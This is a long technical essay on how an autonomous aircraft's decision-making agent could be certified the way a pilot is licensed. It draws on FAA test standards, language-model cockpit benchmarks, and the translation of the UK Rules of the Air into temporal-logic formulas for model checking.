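# Certifying an autonomous aircraft's decision-making agent as a pilot is licensed

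## Working out what a pilot's licence tests and what it takes for granted

Regulators approve an aircraft through one procedure and license its pilot through another. If software takes over the pilot's decisions, nobody is left to take the pilot's test, and approving the aircraft in the usual way may not show that those decisions are good ones. Some researchers therefore propose examining the software against what people expect of a licensed pilot, partly by proving mathematically how it will decide. An examiner would first need to know what a licence tests.

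### What an applicant has to show today

The ordinary American licence for flying light aircraft is the private pilot certificate. eCFR's *§ 61.103 Eligibility requirements*, the federal regulation as it stood in June 2026, sets the minimum age at 17 (16 for gliders and balloons) and requires an applicant to read, speak, write and understand English. The applicant must pass a knowledge test on the ground and later a practical test in an aircraft. Before each test, an instructor must certify in the applicant's logbook that the applicant is ready. The applicant must also have the minimum flying experience required by the same part of the regulations before taking the practical test. *Private Pilot License Requirements*, a checklist on StudentPilot.com, also lists a medical requirement, which is at least a third-class medical certificate or, for certain operations, qualification under BasicMed.

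The knowledge test is multiple-choice. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Airman Certification Standards Companion Guide for Pilots* (2023), every question has one correct answer, and no answer depends on another. The test centre gives the applicant a report with a code for each question answered wrongly, and the examiner covers those subjects again in the oral part of the practical test. So even a human applicant who barely passed by rote must discuss at least the missed topics with an examiner who can ask for reasons.

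The examiner bases the practical test on the FAA's *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* (2023), which has the force of regulation. It divides flying into twelve areas, from preflight preparation to procedures after landing, and each area into tasks. Most tasks have elements for knowledge, risk management and skill, which the FAA describes as what an applicant must "know, consider, and do".

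In the power-off stall task, the pilot deliberately lets the wing lose lift with the engine throttled back, as might happen on a badly flown approach to land. The applicant must pick a starting height that lets the exercise finish at least 1,500 feet above the ground in a single-engine aeroplane, hold the heading within 10 degrees if flying straight, and recover promptly once the wing has fully stalled. Parts of this task are nearly a software specification already, but others are far from one, such as the requirements to recognise an approaching stall "using sight, sound, or feel" and to manage the risk of distraction and of doing things in the wrong order. The risk items in the instrument-flying tasks include knowing when to ask for help or declare an emergency as a situation deteriorates, for which the standard gives no number.

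For the spin awareness task, the FAA lists what the applicant must understand about spins and how to recover from them, but intentionally leaves the skills section blank. The applicant has to explain the recovery but doesn't have to fly it. The examiner accepts knowledge as evidence of how the applicant would act, which is sensible for a human but questionable for a program.

The diversion task, in which the pilot has to fly somewhere other than the planned destination, tests judgment most directly. According to the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), the examiner invents a problem at some point on the cross-country leg, then assesses how safely the applicant gets the aircraft to another airport and how and why they chose it. AOPA warns applicants against choosing an alternate beforehand, because it may not suit the problem the examiner invents.

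### Turning the licence into requirements on software

If software is going to do a job for which people need a licence, the licence is a natural place to look for requirements. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) built a procedure on that idea in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*. They start from the problem that specifications for systems that include a human describe the machine in detail but the pilot only vaguely, because everybody assumes that a trained pilot will behave professionally. When software replaces the pilot, the specification is just as vague about the agent, the software component that makes the high-level decisions a pilot would make.

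Their procedure begins with what the licence assesses. They propose assessing physical skills, such as the fine adjustments of a landing, through simulation and tests of the component skills. To assess knowledge of procedures and regulations, they propose scenarios in which the agent can behave properly only by using that knowledge. The assessor can run the scenarios and watch, or can prove formally that certain properties always hold. They add a quality they call ethical normalisation, a grasp of which rules matter most. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that is certain to crash. Its operator should warn air traffic control and fly through a geofence (a virtual boundary) around unpopulated land rather than respect the boundary and crash on a town.

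Examiners do not check some capacities because practically every adult has them. Pilots know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. They can hear or feel that something is wrong with an aircraft, and may recognise even an unfamiliar sound as bad. They do not want to die, so nobody tests whether they would crash on purpose. Fisher and colleagues also see no need to consider impulsiveness or an ego that cannot take criticism in software, though both matter in a human candidate. That seems right for a program whose rules somebody wrote by hand, but it is less obvious for systems that learned from human writing, because some of these systems explain away inconvenient warnings.

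The law is the third source of requirements, and here the procedure covers justified departures as well as the rules themselves. Which rules are hard constraints and which may give way? How would the agent recognise a situation in which one should give way, and how would it choose what to do then? Fisher and colleagues suggest attaching costs to bad outcomes, so that an aircraft that must come down on either a heap of rubbish or the car parked beside it picks the rubbish, and any harm to a person costs more than any damage to property. (They assign such choices to a separate layer of the agent, above the one that follows rules.)

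Designers built the cockpit for human hands and reaction times, and for an operator who needs a moment to take in the situation before assuming control. They also relied on the operator's common sense. Fisher and colleagues point out that no regulation requires a pilot to keep checking that the aircraft has both wings. A human would notice a missing wing, but an agent might register only the instability and choose manoeuvres that need two wings. Fisher and colleagues also mention a real flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts; the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Developers replacing the pilot can keep the existing interface, add a second one for the software, or replace the existing one altogether.

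The table below applies the procedure to diversion. The licensing rows draw on CFI Notebook's *Private Pilot (Airplane) Diversion Lesson Plan*, a teaching aid for flight instructors, which counts two knowledge elements, five risk elements and six skills in the FAA's task. CFI Notebook also lists the five risks in full. Fisher and colleagues provide the method and several of the assumptions but do not work through this case, so the last column illustrates what a developer applying for approval of an agent might offer.

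| Source of the item | What the pilot does | How an applicant could show it for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licence: risk | Recognises circumstances that make diversion prudent | Prove that the agent adopts the goal of diverting whenever it believes fuel or weather at the destination will fall outside set limits; then run simulated problems that its developers have not seen |
| Licence: risk and skill | Selects a suitable airport and route | Prove that the agent never selects an airport it believes to be closed, out of range or too short; test it with notices of closure that arrive in flight |
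| Licence: risk | Uses available resources, such as automation and controllers | Run scenarios in which a controller's report contradicts the stored data, and others in which no stored airport is usable |
| Licence: risk | Copes with distraction and keeps tasks in order | Send many alerts at once and measure whether the agent still decides in time |
| Licence: risk | Watches for collision hazards | Put other traffic on the new route in simulation; test the sensors separately |
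| Assumed capacity | Allows passengers time to strap in | Write the delay down as a requirement, with exceptions for urgent descents, and check the timing |
| Assumed capacity | Hears or feels a fault and thinks of landing | Fit sensors for vibration and sound; inject faults and see whether the agent reconsiders its destination |
| Assumed capacity | Wants to arrive alive | Rank the outcomes explicitly; prove that the agent never prefers an option it believes will end in a crash when it has a safer one |
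| Law | Follows clearances and airspace limits, and departs from them for good reason | State which rules may yield and to what; prove that the agent breaks one only under those conditions and tells the controller |
| Interface | Talks on the radio, reads charts, turns knobs | Decide whether to keep, extend or replace each control, then test the link between agent and equipment |
| Interface | Sees that a damaged aircraft cannot manage the longer leg | Require the agent to compare actual with expected performance before it accepts a route |

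The rows taken directly from the licence are already written down, but they still need work before a machine could check them. For example, "prudent" has to become a set of limits. The other rows need most of the work, and several of them don't concern decisions at all. The diversion task doesn't mention a pilot's hearing, yet without it the agent has nothing to decide about. Hearing was taken for granted in a human pilot, but for the agent it becomes a requirement on the aircraft's equipment. The agent's examiner and the people who approve the airframe would have to agree on who tests that equipment.

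The table should also have a row requiring the agent to continue to its planned destination when nothing stands in the way. No examiner would think of testing a human for this, but an agent that diverted for the slightest reason, or never took off, would satisfy most of the other rows. Fisher and colleagues raise the same difficulty about an automated air traffic controller, which could prevent all conflicts by grounding every aircraft. They want regulators to state how much traffic the system must handle.

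The list can be shorter for a system with a limited role. An autopilot that works only at cruising altitude needs none of the items on landing, as Fisher and colleagues observe, although every human pilot must learn to land.

### Why the written paper transfers badly

A multiple-choice test works for people because they cannot memorise every possible question, so passing is evidence of some ability to reason about flying. Fisher and colleagues argue that this inference fails for software, which could store all the answers and be unable to use any of them. According to the FAA guide, a proctor can refuse a calculator if it is unclear that its memory can be wiped, and candidates may not bring into the examination room any device that can store and retrieve information related to the test, a description that also fits a software candidate.

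Most of the evidence on the size of the gap between knowing what to do and doing it comes from large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text. They differ from the agents that people have usually proposed to verify, whose rules a programmer writes out, but they are the software that researchers have given aviation tests.

Language models do fairly well on knowledge alone. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered 82.7% correctly, against about 95% for aviation professionals. The human figure comes from an informal quiz of a few people at a conference, so the twelve-point gap is rough. The test also differs from a pilot's exam, since half of its questions concern airport ground operations and only 17% concern FAA regulations. The models did worst on the regulations questions, getting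 53% wrong on average in the group that Brooker and Hughes analysed, though some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the answer key.

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what is needed, because it tests what models do in a simulated cockpit. The simulation covers the controls and instruments of two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. The model acts as the pilot monitoring, who watches the systems and works the switches while someone else flies. It faces 73 emergencies, including engine failures, fires and landing gear that will not come down. It can read instruments and set controls, but it can get the engine running only by taking the right steps. A run succeeds if the model reaches every goal of the procedure in the manufacturer's handbook without breaking any safety constraint along the way. A dangerous action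 fails the run even if the model later corrects it.

The best of the twelve models, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6% of its runs. Two of the others had also answered the *Pre-Flight* questions, with similar scores. Brooker and Hughes report 77.3% for a compressed version of Qwen3.5-122B and 75.7% for gemini-3.5-flash. In the cockpit, the Qwen model succeeded in 12.3% of its runs and gemini-3.5-flash in 59.4%.

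Some of that drop may come from not knowing the procedures. The written questions were mostly about other subjects, and Yuan and colleagues gave the models no checklist, whereas the Cessna handbook asks pilots to memorise only the immediate actions, which it prints in bold. A model might know the regulations well and never have learned step nine of the electrical fire procedure. But the repeated runs suggest that missing knowledge does not explain the whole drop. Each model tried each emergency three times, and for ten of the twelve models, more than half of the steps left out in a failed run were carried out in another run of the same emergency, so the models knew those steps but did not use them reliably. In one run, a model read the warning of an electrical fire that was still burning, decided the warning was probably left over from a fire already out, and acted on that.

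Another group of failures came from twenty tasks in which models tended to give confident reasons that sound right for aircraft in general but contradict the handbook for the aircraft in question. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of its runs on those tasks and in 80% on twenty comparison tasks. A written exam about flying in general would not catch this problem and might reward it.

The models more often left a procedure incomplete than did something dangerous. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the procedure's critical outcomes but left other items undone, and GPT-5.6-sol broke a safety constraint in fewer than 3% of its runs. The models date from the summer of 2026 or earlier, none are from Anthropic, and the scores will soon be out of date. For anyone designing an examination, the important finding is the gap between the written and cockpit results.

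None of this tests the whole of a pilot's judgment. The emergencies do not include choosing an airport under pressure, and *PilotBench* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 41 models predict an aircraft's track and attitude on real flight data, not how well they make decisions. It would be useful to test a language model on diversion in the FAA's sense, with an invented problem and an examiner who asks for reasons.

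### Best performance and dependable performance

A practical test is a single performance, which works fairly well for people, but software's best attempt can be far better than what it does reliably. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when a family counted as passed only if the model got every variant right on every repeated try.

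Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one model had got wrong during the design, so the absolute numbers overstate how often models fail on simple questions in general. Even so, models that scored almost perfectly on one sitting did much worse on consistency. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. The pictures showed everyday things, not cockpit views, but the result is a reason for concern about an agent that depends on a learned component to see the runway.

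Yuan and colleagues found the same thing in cockpit emergencies. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 72.6% of single runs but passed all three runs on only 53.4% of the emergencies (39 of 73). If every emergency had been equally hard and every run independent, the second figure would have been about 38% (0.726 cubed), so its failures were concentrated in certain emergencies. It handled some of the others every time, and an examiner who happened to pick those would have seen no failures. Two other models, qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash, had similar success rates on single runs, at 58.9% and 59.4%, but passed all three runs on 50.7% and 42.5% of the emergencies, so an examiner could not have learned from a single flight test which was more reliable.

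### What a few observed behaviours can support

The problem extends beyond language models. Any examiner has to infer how an applicant will handle many situations from seeing a few. An examiner who has watched one diversion around imaginary bad weather trusts the applicant to deal with smoke in the cabin, a sick passenger and a closed runway. That inference is reasonable mostly because the applicant is a person. People who can handle the diversion can usually make a decent attempt at the others because they understand what smoke means and want to get down, neither of which depends on the syllabus. The examiner knows this from a lifetime of experience with people but has no such experience with the agent.

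The objection takes a different form for an agent with hand-written rules than for the language models. Such an agent may do the same thing every time, so repeated runs would reveal nothing. But if its programmers wrote plans for weather and low fuel and forgot smoke, the examiner can't learn how it would handle smoke from its flawless performance in the other two. A person with a gap in training improvises, whereas the program may have no applicable plan and carry on towards its destination.

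The reply is that the background assumptions are not mystical. Somebody can write them down and test for them, as the second and fourth parts of the procedure require, and software is in some ways the easier candidate. Nobody can put a student pilot through ten thousand diversions or fly the same engine fire until the student gets it wrong. With an agent that is routine, and for the decision-making part an applicant may be able to check every possible run of the program. On this view the human licence relies on shared nature because it has to, and an examination of software could replace trust with evidence. (Whether some of a pilot's competence resists being written down at all, as tacit skill, is a further dispute.)

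This is a good reply for the items on the list, but it is hard to know when the list is complete. Fisher and colleagues concede that things a system must never do can be hard to list because a human operator would find them too obvious to mention. Regulators usually assess risk by assuming that the possible hazards are finite in number, that engineers can identify them all beforehand, and that they will not change during the system's life. Fisher and colleagues consider these assumptions shaky in a complex environment, and if the software keeps learning in service, nobody can fully predict its behaviour either. The people writing the list are also badly placed to see what is missing, because they share the assumptions they are trying to find.

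Indirect methods can close some of the gaps. Licensed pilots and the agent could fly the same simulated scenarios, and every disagreement would indicate either a fault in the agent or an expectation that nobody had written down. Brooker and Hughes found errors in their own answer key in a similar way, by checking questions where nearly all the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Broad requirements also help. "If the aircraft is not responding as expected, drop any plan that needs its full performance" covers the missing wing and many faults that no one has imagined, though it would cause some needless diversions and rely heavily on the sensors. A narrow job also needs a shorter list of requirements. The list for a cargo aircraft flying one route over open water, for example, doesn't need to cover seat belts.

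None of these makes the list of requirements complete, and it is hard to see what could. The applicant can reasonably hope to show that the list covers a stated job under stated conditions. Even checking every possible run of the program would test only the requirements on the list, so an agent could pass and still lack something every student pilot already has at the first lesson.

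## Writing the Rules of the Air as formulas

The law is one part of the list that somebody has already written down. In Britain, the relevant law is the Rules of the Air, which govern how pilots fly in relation to other traffic, the ground and air traffic control. A model checker, a program that automatically searches every possible run of another program for violations, cannot use these rules in English, so somebody first has to turn each one into a logical formula, called a property. The checker tests the agent only against these properties, so any part of a rule that the formula leaves out goes untested.

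The formulas use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒). The box □ means "always", at every moment from now on. The diamond ◇ means "eventually", now or at some later moment. The position of the box changes a formula's meaning. The formula □(x ⇒ y) means that whenever x is true, y is true at that same moment, whereas x ⇒ □y means that if x is true now, y is true now and at every later moment.

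### Three rules, step by step

In 2011 Webster, Fisher and colleagues translated three of the British rules into formulas in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They looked for clear rules that mattered on an ordinary flight and might conflict with one another. They left out rules with specific heights and distances, because their model of the aircraft contained no such quantities.

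The head-on rule applies when two aircraft approach each other head-on, or nearly so, and there is danger of collision. Then "each shall alter its course to the right". The translation squeezes the whole condition into a single yes-or-no message from a sensor, objectIsApproaching. The duty becomes a value of the variable that stores the aircraft's direction, and "shall" becomes the box and the arrow:

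□(objectIsApproaching ⇒ direction = Right)

The formula requires the aircraft's direction to be to the right whenever an object is approaching. This differs slightly from the law. A pilot needs a moment to alter course, but the formula requires that direction in the same step that the object counts as approaching.

Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must "make all turns to the left unless [told otherwise]". Webster and colleagues use the bracketed words to summarise several things that can change the direction of turn, including the traffic pattern, signals on the ground and a controller.

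□((changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectIsApproaching) ⇒ ¬(direction = Right))

Under this formula, an aircraft that has to change heading near an aerodrome must not turn right unless it has been told otherwise or something is approaching. The original rule is to turn left, but an aircraft that needs to turn and flies straight on would also satisfy the formula. The exception for when something is approaching was added, and it gives the head-on rule priority.

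The taxi rule is the simplest. Without permission, an aircraft "shall not taxi on the apron or the manoeuvring area".

□(state = TaxiingToRunwayHoldPosition ⇒ haveATCTaxiClearance)

Under this formula, the aircraft must have clearance from air traffic control whenever it is taxiing out to the holding position by the runway. The formula leaves out taxiing back after landing, which the law also covers.

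Webster and colleagues then wrote a second version of the agent as a BDI agent, meaning that they programmed it in terms of beliefs (its information), desires or goals (what it wants) and intentions (what it is committed to doing). A belief in this sense is an entry in the program's store. With B for "the agent believes", and with the names slightly shortened, the three formulas become:

□(B approaching ⇒ B direction(right))

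□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

These formulas concern whether the agent decides properly on the information it has, which is fair to ask of a pilot too. But an agent that misheard the controller and wrongly recorded a clearance would still satisfy the taxi formula. Checking whether the agent's beliefs are true is up to whoever tests the sensors and the radio link.

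### The conflict between the head-on rule and the aerodrome rule

In the belief version, the aerodrome formula has lost the condition that nothing is approaching. That turns out to matter.

Suppose that at some moment the agent believes an object is approaching. By the head-on formula, it also believes that its direction is right. Now suppose that at the same moment it believes that it must change heading and that it is near an aerodrome, and has no belief that anyone has told it otherwise. By the aerodrome formula, it does not believe that its direction is right. The agent can't both hold and lack the same belief, so no such moment exists. If the two formulas always hold, so does this one:

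□¬(B approaching ∧ B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise)

Yet an aircraft near an airfield can meet another head-on just when it needs to turn. An examiner can infer from the agent passing both checks only that the four entries never appear together in its store, not that the agent handles this situation well.

The plans that Webster and colleagues print suggest how this happens. When the sensor reports an approaching object and the navigation system asks for a new heading, the agent starts only the plan for dealing with the object. That plan records that the direction is right, then that an object is approaching, but not that the heading must change. So the agent probably avoids the collision first, which is sensible. The aerodrome formula doesn't apply at that moment because one of its conditions is missing from the store. If a programmer later tidied the code so that it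 recorded every navigation request on arrival, the same sensible turn could fail the check.

Restoring the missing condition fixes this. The priority of collision avoidance is then explicit in the formula, where a regulator can read it and disagree, and no longer depends on the program's internal bookkeeping.

Another gap in the head-on rule is that it covers only two aircraft. *Decentralized Air Traffic Management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2021) sets out simple right-of-way rules, including turns to the right, that always keep two aircraft apart on a grid of routes if no third aircraft is in the conflict. With more aircraft, the number of possible configurations grows quickly, and resolving all of them requires a higher-level logic that gives each aircraft its own priority. The way those priorities are assigned then affects fairness as well as safety.

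### Passing because the condition never arises

An "if x then y" formula is false only when x is true and y is false, so if x never happens, the formula is true. Logicians call this a vacuous pass. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which holds for any system that never generates a request.

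Vacuous passes are common in practice. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote researchers at IBM's laboratory in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first checks of a new hardware design. Each of those passes pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. The figure dates from 1997 and comes from hardware, so it is not an estimate for aircraft agents, but all three formulas from 2011 have a form that can pass vacuously. An agent that never moved would pass them, as it would most of the diversion requirements, provided its sensors were off.

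Reading a formula more carefully often won't reveal that it is vacuous, because that can depend on the system. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) uses the property □[0,5](req ⇒ ◇[0,10] ack), which means that any request in the first five time units gets an acknowledgement within ten. This is a good requirement, but it is vacuous on any system in which no request ever comes.

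An easy extra check guards against this. For each formula □(x ⇒ y), the examiner also checks □¬x, "x never happens", and hopes that it fails. If it does, the model checker reports a counterexample, a run in which x happens and the rule therefore applies. For the head-on rule, this would be a flight on which something approached. The same check is worth doing for combinations of conditions. If the examiner looked for a run containing all four of the beliefs above, the checker would find none, which would reveal the conflict between the two rules.

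### Three collision rules and one formula

By 2014 Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, had extended the work to seven requirements from the Rules of the Air. Three of the seven concern collisions. There is the head-on rule again. There is the commander's duty to take "all possible measures" to avoid hitting another aircraft, even when flying with clearance from a controller. And there is a ban on flying so close to other aircraft as to create a danger of collision. All three become the same formula:

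□(B intruderAircraft ⇒ ◇B flightPhase(emergencyAvoid))

Whenever the agent believes an intruder aircraft is on a collision course, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency avoidance phase of flight.

The formula omits the right turn, and "eventually" sets no deadline. An agent that entered the avoidance phase ten minutes after the other aircraft had passed or collided with it would still satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues explain that once the agent selects this phase, a separate route planner works out a path to the right around the intruder and the flight control system flies it. They assume that both work correctly. They argue that changing phase amounts to taking all possible measures because this agent has no other way to avoid a collision.

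Dividing the work like this is normal engineering, and the paper states its assumptions openly. But for the head-on rule, the assumptions contain most of the rule. Checking the agent can't show that the planner turns right, or that it does so in time, so someone still has to show both. The reading of "all possible measures" also means, oddly, that the fewer options a designer gives the agent, the more easily it meets the duty. More would have to be proved about an agent that could also climb or warn the controller. The ban on dangerous proximity concerns how close the aircraft gets, but its formula covers only what the agent does after a detection, so flying too close to an intruder that the sensor misses can never violate the formula.

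The same study translates another rule in two ways, and the second is better. British law forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure without written permission. The first translation again requires only that the agent eventually enter the avoidance phase after an alert. The second is □¬B separationUnsafe, where the agent acquires the belief separationUnsafe exactly when the distance to the intruder falls below 500 feet. Like the law, this formula forbids coming within 500 feet. It requires an environment model (the stand-in for sensors, traffic and controllers during checking) that contains positions and distances. Webster and colleagues warn that with such a detailed model the check can again pass vacuously, because the intruder's modelled path may never trigger the sensor.

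The weather rule went wrong in the opposite direction and came out too strict. An aircraft that can't reach its destination's controllers by radio must not set off for certain aerodromes if the forecast there shows visibility below 10 km or cloud below 1,500 feet. With "bad" for the whole set of conditions, the formula has this shape:

□((B waitingAtRamp ∧ bad) ⇒ □B waitingAtRamp)

The second box means "forever". Once the agent has seen a bad forecast while parked, it must stay there even if the weather clears. The agent also passed this check, so either no run contained a bad forecast or every aircraft that received one stayed at the ramp forever. Passing the check doesn't show which. A formula closer to the law is □((B waitingAtRamp ∧ bad) ⇒ next B waitingAtRamp), where "next" means at the following step. It keeps the aircraft parked while the forecast is bad and lets it leave once the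 forecast improves.

### Phrases that resist translation

After landing, an aircraft must move clear of the landing area "as soon as it is possible to do so". "Eventually" is too weak for this, since an aircraft that sat on the runway all afternoon would comply. Webster and colleagues suggest requiring the agent to give the order at the next step, or using a checker that handles real time, so that the formula can require something to happen within, say, five seconds. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe logics built for this, such as metric temporal logic and signal temporal logic, which attach time limits to the operators. In these, ◇[0,T] means "within T time units". The head-on rule could then regain both of the things it lost in 2014:

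□(B headOnIntruder ⇒ ◇[0,T] B direction(right))

Someone still has to choose T. For the head-on rule that seems manageable, because engineers can work it out from closing speeds and turn rates. "As soon as possible" is harder, because no fixed number fits every case. Five seconds may be impossible for a heavy aircraft rolling out at speed and too long for a light one beside an exit. Whether an aircraft acted as soon as possible depends on what else it could have done. Sogokon and colleagues make the same point about a robot that has to take the shortest path, where a checker can't tell from one run that the path was shortest and has to compare it with all the other runs. The usual temporal logics describe one run at a time, so they can't express that comparison.

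Basic linear temporal logic also cannot express that something is always possible. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that must always be able to get back to a certain place. The aviation equivalent would be a requirement that the aircraft always has a usable airfield within reach, which is close to what a careful pilot keeps in mind on a long flight. Computation tree logic can express this because it has operators for "on at least one possible future", but there are other properties it cannot express.

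Writing "danger of collision" as a formula takes a measurement as well as an operator. In 2014 Webster and colleagues assumed a safe distance of at least 500 feet, borrowed from the rule on low flying. Time is a better guide than distance alone, because two aircraft closing at 300 knots cover 500 feet in about one second, while two flying side by side at that distance may be in no danger. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a monitor for the similar phrase "well clear", the separation that an unmanned aircraft must keep from other traffic. The monitor calculates from the two aircraft's relative positions and velocities when they will be closest horizontally and when they will be at the same height, and it uses both times in determining whether they are still well clear.

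Researchers on automated cars have done much the same with German traffic law, which requires a driver to keep a distance "large enough" to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the distance v·t + v²/2a − u²/2b, where v is the car's speed, t its reaction time and a its strongest braking, and u and b are the speed and strongest braking of the vehicle ahead. If both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, the reaction time is one second, and the strongest braking is 6 metres per second squared for the car and 8 for the vehicle ahead, the distance is about 49 metres. The formula is precise and fits the purpose of the law, but its result depends on assumptions about how hard the vehicle ahead can brake, which the law does not specify.

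Some rules are even harder to formalise. Webster and colleagues list "likelihood", "knowledge", "expectation" and "the other pilot's intention" among the ideas that the Rules of the Air use without defining them. Belief operators can express some of these. Sogokon and colleagues see no present way to formalise requirements that refer to what a pilot of a certain skill level could do.

### How much people have translated, and how well machines do it

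The British rules, as published in 2010, contained about 15,000 words plus pictures. The 2011 study covered three of the rules. The largest attempt that Webster and colleagues mention is Liu's 2012 master's thesis at Liverpool, which put sixty rules into temporal logic but did not focus on checking an aircraft against them. In 2023, Sogokon and colleagues judged that formalising the whole document would be impractical.

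Even a short, simple rulebook is hard to write as formulas. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (Varanasi, Meng and colleagues, 2022) turns ten safety rules for model aircraft flyers into a logic program that works from a yes-or-no questionnaire. The first rule forbids flying in a "careless or reckless manner". The program treats flyers as careless or reckless if they have a history of violations, so it passes a reckless beginner who has none and fails a past offender who has reformed. Two other rules in the published listing seem to be missing a "not", so the program would reject a flyer who uses a safety line to protect spectators.

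Language models can now produce formulas in bulk with little effort. None of the recent studies of automated translation used the Rules of the Air, but several used similar material. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, and it translated 49 correctly. It found 98.5% of the basic statements but often combined them wrongly. When the model only broke each sentence into a tree of parts and fixed rules assembled the formula, accuracy rose to 88.4%.

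The error rates depend partly on which translation is counted as correct. One of the failures was on a requirement to average the readings of two navigation modules unless the system switched to a single module or the GPS signal came back. GPT-4o translated "unless" as "and not", which is how Webster and colleagues handled "unless told otherwise", but Ma and colleagues wanted "until". The standard definition of "p until q" requires q to happen at some point, so a flight on which both modules worked to the end and GPS never returned would violate the "until" formula.

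*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 software requirements, five times each. The share of correct formulas at the first attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The hardest requirement was a short one that allowed manual override except under two conditions, which the models got right only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula meant, in effect, "always, if neither condition holds, override is allowed next". A system that also allows override when both conditions hold would satisfy this formula, even though the requirement forbids it. The next hardest, at 27%, was a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while the others listen. The Rules of the Air contain many permissions and exceptions like these.

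*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses twenty legal rules that German courts derived from the meaning of a solid white line on the road. GPT-4.1 translated 60% of them correctly into the programming language Prolog when it worked directly from the ordinary wording. It translated 75% correctly when the prompt made it first spell out who does what and describe the scene, including facts any driver would take for granted, such as that the line separates opposing traffic. With only twenty rules, the difference is three rules.

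*World2Rules* (Wang et al., 2026) derives aviation safety rules from reports of accidents and violations instead of legal text. On 300 violation reports, GPT-4o alone reached an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 70.4%. A system that used a logic solver to check the proposed rules for consistency reached 94.0% with no false alarms, which implies that it missed about one case in nine.

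The best models of late 2026 are ahead of all these and would probably do better. Any remaining errors would still be hard to notice. Ma and colleagues call them "silent failures", because the formula is grammatical and looks reasonable but means something else. Newcomb and Ochoa found that GPT 5.2 got at least one of five attempts right for 93% of the requirements, but that helps only if somebody can tell which one. They recommend having the model explain each formula and drawing it as a timeline. Another safeguard is to write down a few runs that plainly break the rule and check that the formula rejects each one. This would have exposed the error in the override formula, which accepts a forbidden override. Someone with no training in logic could have spotted it.

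### Whether the meaning survives

A sceptic can accept all these repairs and still object to writing the rules as formulas. The Rules of the Air work because their readers are trained pilots. "Danger of collision" is deliberately vague so that it covers situations the drafters had not imagined. Replacing it with 500 feet or 30 seconds creates a different rule, and designers will design to meet that number. Something similar has happened with automated cars. Researchers at Mobileye, a driving-technology company, turned the duty of reasonable care into five precise rules, such as not cutting in recklessly. Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that these rules ensure the car is not to blame for an accident, when the aim should be to avoid accidents altogether.

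Somebody always has to interpret the rules, and writing them as formulas lets everyone inspect and criticise the interpretation. Sogokon and colleagues point out that in a driving test the examiner applies a personal reading of the Highway Code and watches for violations of that reading. Nobody can inspect it, and another examiner may have a different one. Writing the rules in logic exposed the clash near the aerodrome, the aircraft stuck at the ramp and the duty that shrinks with the agent's abilities. A regulator could settle each of these with a sentence or two.

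The reply is convincing for questions about how rules fit together, such as which aircraft gives way, who counts as having permission and when a restriction ends. The English text leaves some of these open by accident, and human pilots would benefit from the answers too. The reply is less convincing for "danger of collision" and "as soon as possible", where the vagueness is useful. These terms still need a number, because a model checker can't test anything else, and the regulator should set it rather than each manufacturer. If two aircraft meet head-on and their manufacturers chose different thresholds, one may turn while the other carries on, which defeats the rule's purpose of making each predictable to the other. But the regulator could publish the number as a minimum and keep the English text in force as well, so that an agent that met the threshold and still flew dangerously would have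 broken the law.

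## Checking every decision the agent can take

Once the rules are written as formulas, an examiner can test the agent against them. The examiner needs the agent's program, a model of its environment, and a model checker that runs the program and the environment model together in every way they can combine.

### How a check runs

Webster and colleagues call their agent the Executive and wrote it in Gwendolen, a language for programming BDI agents. A Gwendolen program is mainly a list of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals, and the steps to take if the condition holds. *Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation* (Webster, Cameron and colleagues, 2012) describes a version with 23 plans. One of them is triggered by an alert that another aircraft is approaching head-on, and its condition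 is that the agent believes it is in some phase of flight, such as cruise. The agent then stores the current phase so that it can return to it later, records that it is now in the emergency avoidance phase, and sends the change to the autopilot.

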